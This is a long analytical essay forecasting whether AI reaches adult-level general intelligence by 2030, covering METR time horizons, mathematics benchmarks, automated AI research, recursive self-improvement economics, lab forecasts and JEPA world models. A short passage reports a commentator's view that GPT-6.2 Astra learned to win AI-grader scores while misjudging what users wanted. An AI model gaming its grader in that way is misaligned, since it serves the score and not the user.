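In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

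A shortage of long tasks causes much more uncertainty. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. METR now warns that any horizon measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

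METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Agents have also completed a few much larger projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Sarma and colleagues list autonomous multiweek software projects among the developments that should make people reconsider long AGI timelines. These projects nearly fit that description, but they were unusually well specified. A compiler's author knows exactly what the finished program must do and can test it on existing code.

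### When would agents reach month-long tasks?

The answer depends mostly on how quickly the horizon doubles. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months, based on models since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), published before the March correction, gave 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

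A working month is about 167 hours. The table starts from Mythos Preview's results in March 2026 and uses their lower bound of 16 hours as the actual value.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |

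All four dates fall before 2030, which explains why people who accept the carry-over premise give such high estimates. But the dates are less precise than they look, because the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month.

Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The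 best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so trends fitted across 2023 and 2024 probably overstate how fast they were improving.

The faster trend may also have a temporary cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer who raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much computing for reinforcement learning without spending more overall, but this can happen only once. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total budget. As of October 2026, AI was still on the faster trend, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

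AI help with research could instead shorten the doubling time. METR concluded in November that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### Mathematics

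Mathematics shows how far this kind of training can go when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Errors in the original problems may explain some of the early failures, but a gain of more than 90 points is far too large for them to be the main explanation. On FrontierMath as a whole, Todd gives 40% for the end of 2025 and 94% for September 2026, years ahead of most forecasts.

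These problems already had known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved an open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. As of December 2026 the solution is still unconfirmed. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated it and that doing so could take several years. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding a prize.

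Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are more reliable because they include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and judge whether the theorem is important. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. The proofs are good evidence that models trained on checkable problems can produce new ideas. They do not test the carry-over premise, though, because a computer can check a formal proof even when nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true, while biology, management and law have no equivalent of a proof checker such as Lean.

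### Tasks that are messy or hard to check

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. When METR divided its original tasks by messiness, no model then available succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. That result is well over a year old and is a poor guide to what current models can do. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

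The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are getting better at this sort of work. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

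Research tasks show the gap between carrying out a project and deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two then-unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please. The study does show that an agent can write and run all the code for a research project without producing research that specialists accept.

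Newer models have not closed the gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. As an organisation that studies AI, Epoch AI gives its staff unusually demanding work, so the models might do better elsewhere.

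### Can developers reward what they cannot check?

Sceptics attribute this pattern to reinforcement learning's need for a score on every attempt. In much of human work, people disagree about how good an attempt was or find out only years later. A laboratory can generate a million coding problems with automatic tests, but it can't run research careers in such numbers to see which early choices worked. If models improve mainly on tasks that can be scored, their results in mathematics and coding will keep rising while general intelligence remains far off.

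Supporters reply that some of what a model learns, such as planning, noticing a mistake and trying another approach, is useful in any field. The improvement in evaluation design fits this view but doesn't prove that skills carry over between fields, since a developer may have trained its models directly on similar tasks, and outsiders usually can't tell.

Developers can also create scores by asking experts to list the criteria for a good legal memo or financial model, then having another AI model grade each attempt against the list. OpenAI's latest results suggest that models are improving at such professional work, though they don't show what training caused the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal test of longer assignments in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches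 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company says GPT-6.2 Astra also passed more than twice as many assignments as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of legal work. OpenAI designed the first test and reported both results.

A model trained against an imperfect grader may learn to get high scores instead of doing the job well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the failure one would expect from such training.

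A bolder reply is that it doesn't matter if most jobs can't be marked automatically, because enough of AI research can be. On this view, agents could speed up AI research, and the resulting systems would then find a way to learn everything else. METR tested part of this idea in 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score is the training time, which is easy to check. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

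The agents had a reliable score to work towards and still achieved little, so the lack of such a score cannot be the only obstacle. They started from the contest's 78th record, which people had already optimised heavily, so few easy improvements were left. The models tested were also older than those that produced the mathematical proofs. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that agents will be good at all research whose outcome a computer can measure.

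### Starting from real work

The extrapolation to month-long tasks looks quite different if it starts from the work that AI companies give their agents. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. Task length would have to double 9.3 times to get from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a month. Agents would reach that point in late 2029 if the length doubled every four months, and in early 2032 if it doubled every seven.

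Reliability may be growing even more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, unaided success at the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve through the two figures for each month suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly moved. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but Naam also found slow growth at 80% in the fuller data. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI itself raises this possibility, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

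If the 50% horizon on real work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach one month around mid-2029. An agent that finishes half of its month-long projects would be very valuable to a company that can check the results. It would not yet match a well-educated adult across most cognitive tasks, because people are expected to finish most of what they start, and because reinforcement learning, like pretraining, gives the agent no lasting memory of the job.

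A rating of "medium" therefore seems right for this programme by itself, meaning perhaps a 20% to 40% chance of reaching the standard of a well-educated adult by 2030. A chance near zero is hard to defend, because performance has risen steeply in mathematics and improved steadily on judgement tasks. A "medium-high" rating would require reliability on messy work to start improving much faster than it did in 2026, which would most likely happen because AI systems took over a large part of AI research.

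## Using AI to automate AI research

An AI system that is not generally intelligent could still help people build one that is. If it can do enough of an AI laboratory's work, the laboratory may develop the missing abilities, such as lasting memory, years earlier than its staff would have alone. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred people drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with a system as good as one of them could run thousands or even millions of copies.

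People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for different things. Two METR researchers point out that some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean feedback strong enough to make progress faster and faster, or AI that develops its successor without human help (METR, 2026). The weakest kind already exists, since AI companies use their own models every day. The case for general intelligence by 2030 depends on something stronger, though not necessarily full autonomy.

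### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which researchers improve training algorithms, the same chips then produce a more capable model, and that model helps researchers find the next improvement. These improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700.

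Progress can speed up simply because companies hire more people and buy more chips. The nine economists ask when it would keep accelerating without either, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured while progress is steady. Research effort combines human staff, AI agents and the chips that run experiments. The other two quantities, also ratios of growth rates, measure how much a more capable model adds to research effort and how much more capable a model becomes when its training algorithm improves.

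Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles research effort. The last two quantities then multiply to 1, so everything depends on the return to research. If twice the effort also produces discoveries twice as fast, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next ones take:

| Doubling of efficiency | Return of 2 | Return of 0.5 |
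|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |

With a return of 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but research effort has doubled, so the work takes less time. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, which outpaces the growth in research effort, so progress slows. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion of progress, although the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and firms have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate.

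### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham's group estimates a return to research of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data from Epoch AI suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

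The best available figure is lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The model they were using, or one close to it, was about 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably even lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and making engineers faster does not give them more chips for experiments.

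At 9% the loop has a strength of about 0.6, below the threshold of 1 above which acceleration would sustain itself. If staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take roughly a third longer than the last. But both are still growing, and a loop below the threshold amplifies the gains they produce. At a strength of 0.5, each gain from extra staff or chips produces another half as large, then another a quarter as large, and so on, eventually doubling the original gain. METR's November estimate that development at Anthropic had become about twice as fast would fit such a loop, though growth in staff and chips could explain part of it. AI research by AI could therefore bring general intelligence sooner even if the acceleration never sustains itself.

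The comparison of 9% with 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. It assumes a threefold rise each year, but one of the estimates that Cunningham's group lists is tenfold across the whole training process. That would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. However, a tenfold rise would by itself add 15 points a year to the capabilities index. The best models have gained about that much a year in total, which would mean that the large growth in training compute contributed nothing, so the threefold estimate fits the record better.

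The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. The two METR researchers say that the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain one in the model and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

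### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most direct evidence on the use of AI to automate AI research, and both sell the systems they measure. Anthropic also campaigns for slower AI development, so a high figure for AI's contribution to research supports its policy arguments as well as its sales.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, doing large parts of the work under close direction, but did not reach AL5 in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the index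 on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that its own models assigned the ratings.

The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up much of the rest, so the gain could be larger. But staff may use it for low-priority work that nobody would otherwise have done, which would raise that share without speeding up the most important research.

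OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Agent-workdays measure activity, and much of that activity fails, according to OpenAI's success rates on real tasks and Naam's analysis of them. A system that needs checking this often can still save time, but it cannot yet run a research project.

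### Chips, judgement and work that resists automation

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI agents produced ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips, it would gain only by choosing better experiments or using less computing for each one. Studies of how far extra labour can replace chips are inconclusive. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory that found them might still need more chips to benefit.

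Choosing better experiments takes judgement, which researchers call research taste. The evidence on whether AI can do this is more favourable than it was a year ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. P-Zero had not published its tests, which used tasks with checkable answers. AI has done worse on open-ended projects, as the rejection of the two agent-written papers showed.

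Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves the rest to people. An agent's early gains are therefore a poor guide to its later ones. The agents made only small gains in METR's heavily optimised speedrun contest, which is consistent with this analogy. A more capable agent would find improvements that earlier agents could not, so the argument is about how much each new model adds.

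Even very fast progress on one part of AI research may have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose that training a model has two steps of equal cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that step by 90% cuts the total by 45%, and no further improvement to the same step can cut the total by more than half. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing most of the code.

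The greatest difficulty in forecasting general intelligence is that AI might improve only at work that speeds up AI research. Cunningham's group separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which other jobs require. AI needs only the narrow capabilities to speed up its own development. A company could therefore have software that writes and optimises training code far better than people do while its models still struggle in law or management. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) also questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research.

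Automated research also faces the carry-over problem, but it offers a way round it that ordinary training does not. An agent looking for a higher benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model during use, abilities that pretraining and reinforcement learning have so far failed to provide. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, and an agent that is good at small optimisations may never look for it.

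### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones, starting with the automated coder. An AI company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In the model, an automated coder lets a laboratory build and run experiments faster, while AI systems' research taste keeps improving. The next milestone is an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. After that comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The group defines AGI as top-expert-dominating AI, a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. Its August 2026 update added the time needed to train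 a new AI model whenever the algorithms improve, which makes very fast transitions less likely.

The model estimates the date of the automated coder in three ways. The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the horizon needed at 80% reliability from three years to one. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 4 hours, it will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in early 2029. The date would be earlier if the doublings sped up, but people disagree strongly about whether they will.

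Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the capabilities index. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, how many chips serve customers and how quickly customers adopt the product.

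The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They think an automated coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its time horizon or its maker's revenue. They also expect uplift minus 1, the part of the speed due to AI, to grow at a steadier rate than the time horizon.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. So uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing the less certain figures moves the date a good deal:

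| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 4.2 | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The low starting value comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two groups may not be comparable. By contrast, raising the uplift assumed for an automated coder from 20 to 32 would delay the date by less than four months.

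All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It also clarified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, a point on which it had been inconsistent. Because AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, a forecast of what will actually happen should give later dates.

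Using the model, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Lifland also allows for unknown errors. An earlier version of the model predicted a similar milestone in December 2028, when his own median forecast was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guesses that the biggest difference between his and Kokotajlo's views on the automated coder is their intuition about where progress in coding agents is heading. For the later milestones, they differ mainly in how quickly they expect AI to gain research taste. Kokotajlo estimated that rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1, which Lifland raised to 2.3 in August after seeing P-Zero's results.

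The automated coder may well be the easiest of these milestones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that AI will handle tasks that would take a person hours or days. A laboratory could plausibly stop needing human programmers while still depending on human researchers.

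### Forecasts from companies and panels

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI means a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), so a company could reach this target without general intelligence. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Sam Altman called both this goal and the easier goal of a research intern "plausible" when he announced them in October 2025. OpenAI has met the intern goal on time, by its own measurements.

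Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there is a 60% chance an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He argues in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, and that agents can increasingly do these tasks. His argument is stronger for engineering than for deciding which tasks are worth doing.

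Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The evidence supports him if he means that AI is feeding back into AI research. He may instead mean that AI develops its successor unaided, but Anthropic's own index contradicts that claim, because Claude works under human supervision in every area the company measured. His statement gives no date for general intelligence.

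People outside the companies have been more cautious, and sometimes too cautious. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, as an indicator of AI's usefulness in AI research. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post noted that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but it reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

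In an earlier pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The median was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate forecasts. When participants assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. The sample was tiny and the survey dates from August 2025, but the answers suggest that many participants expected other limits on progress to remain after AI could do research.

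### What rating the evidence supports

For this route to succeed, AI must take over most of the technical work of AI research early enough for the faster research to produce the missing general abilities by the end of 2030. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if nobody slows development down, so 50% is a reasonable estimate after allowing for a possible slowdown. If an automated coder does arrive by then, the chance that it leads to AI at the standard of a well-educated adult by the end of 2030 might also be about 50%. That chance would be higher if the coder arrived in 2028 and much lower if it arrived in late 2029, because laboratories would still need time for experiments and new training runs. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 25% chance that this route succeeds.

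Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates and expects research taste to improve quickly might instead use 75% and 80%, which gives 60% and a rating of "medium-high" or "high". Someone who thinks chips and judgement will hold research back might use 30% and 20%, which gives 6%. "Medium", or roughly 15% to 35%, seems the best rating because the loop still appears to be below the threshold but is getting stronger.

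The agents that would automate AI research are the same ones that laboratories train on checkable tasks, so if one programme succeeds by 2030, the other probably will too. Adding this estimate to the one for reinforcement learning would therefore count many of the same outcomes twice.

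## World models and learning from continuing experience

Some researchers expect progress on language models to stall, whether people or AI agents do the research, because they think these models lack something that more text and more checkable problems can't supply. One group thinks the missing part is a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Another thinks it is continuing experience, in which a system keeps learning from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs.

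Advocates of world models and advocates of learning from continuing experience both claim that language models will fall short and that their own method will succeed. These claims need separate evidence, because a language model's failure at some task doesn't show that a system trained on video would manage it. Suppose language models have a 40% chance of reaching general intelligence by 2030 and world models have a 3% chance, that the two outcomes are independent, and that each method is equally likely to be first if both succeed. If new evidence cuts the language models' chance to 10%, the chance that world models get there first, given that either method succeeds by 2030, rises from about 6% to 22%. But world models still have only a 3% chance of succeeding by then, and the chance that either method does has fallen from 42% to 13%.

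### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. His group there later built V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The training repeats four steps:

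1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' embeddings.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, and training adjusts the encoder and predictor so that the predictions move closer to the copy's embeddings.

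Training minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖, where x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, Ē is a slowly updated copy of E, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions.

The model predicts embeddings because much of a video is unpredictable. Nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be a second later, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details. A JEPA's encoder can omit them and keep the path of a moving car.

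LeCun argues against relying on text because it omits most of what a small child knows about objects. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online. In one version of his calculation, the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. This is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the amount of useful information is far smaller. Children who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, so a large stream of visual data can't be essential.

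Training a JEPA has an obvious shortcut. If the encoder gave every clip the same embedding, every prediction would be perfect and the model would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by using the slow copy for the targets, but the theory behind that trick is incomplete. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a simpler method:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

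The penalty is large when the embeddings don't spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. To calculate it, the software projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and tests the shape of each projection. Identical embeddings would have no prediction error but a high penalty. Developers have to tune only one setting, λ, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

### Planning with the model

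Planning also requires predicting what actions will do. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements. This predictor estimates the next image's embedding from the current image's embedding and a proposed movement.

A person then supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns that into an embedding too. In one test, the planner tried 800 random movements inside the model, kept those whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and sampled new movements around them, repeating the process for ten rounds. The robot made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again. Nobody had to define a reward or train the system on the particular task.

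### Results on robots and in simulated mazes

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The planner moved a cup to the right place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, had success rates of 15% and 10%. The researchers ran only ten trials per object in each laboratory, and they had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. They also gave the planner two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

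*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that success fell to zero without those extra photographs. To fetch the object, the arm first has to move away from its position in the final photograph, and the planner counts any such movement as a step backwards. The researchers, many of them at Meta, then added a second predictor that works over longer time steps. It proposes an intermediate state, and the original predictor finds the movements that reach it.

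| Method | Goal given as | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | Photograph | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, one level | Photograph | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels | Photograph | 70% | 60% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% |
| π0.5-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% |

The last two systems combine vision, language and action in one model. The better one did almost as well as the two-level planner with the cup (one fewer success in 50 trials) but clearly worse with the box. The planner also used about 77 times less training data. This is good evidence that world models learn efficiently, although a photograph and a sentence are different kinds of instruction. However, the longer-range predictor learned from stretches of at most four seconds.

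Longer plans remain difficult because each prediction starts from the last one, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length. Maes and colleagues say their model, which has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than a larger one, is still limited to short horizons. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports that Maes and colleagues' model fails on a longer version of Push-T, a simulated task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position.

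LeCun's 2022 proposal already included a remedy, a stack of JEPAs in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail (summarised in *VJEPA* (2026)). *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) trained such a stack. A simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position and discarded most of the detail about its legs, as the theory predicts. A fourth level lowered success to 63%, and on Push-T even a third level reduced performance, probably because the recordings were too short to train the extra level properly. On real-robot data, the researchers checked the plans only against recordings.

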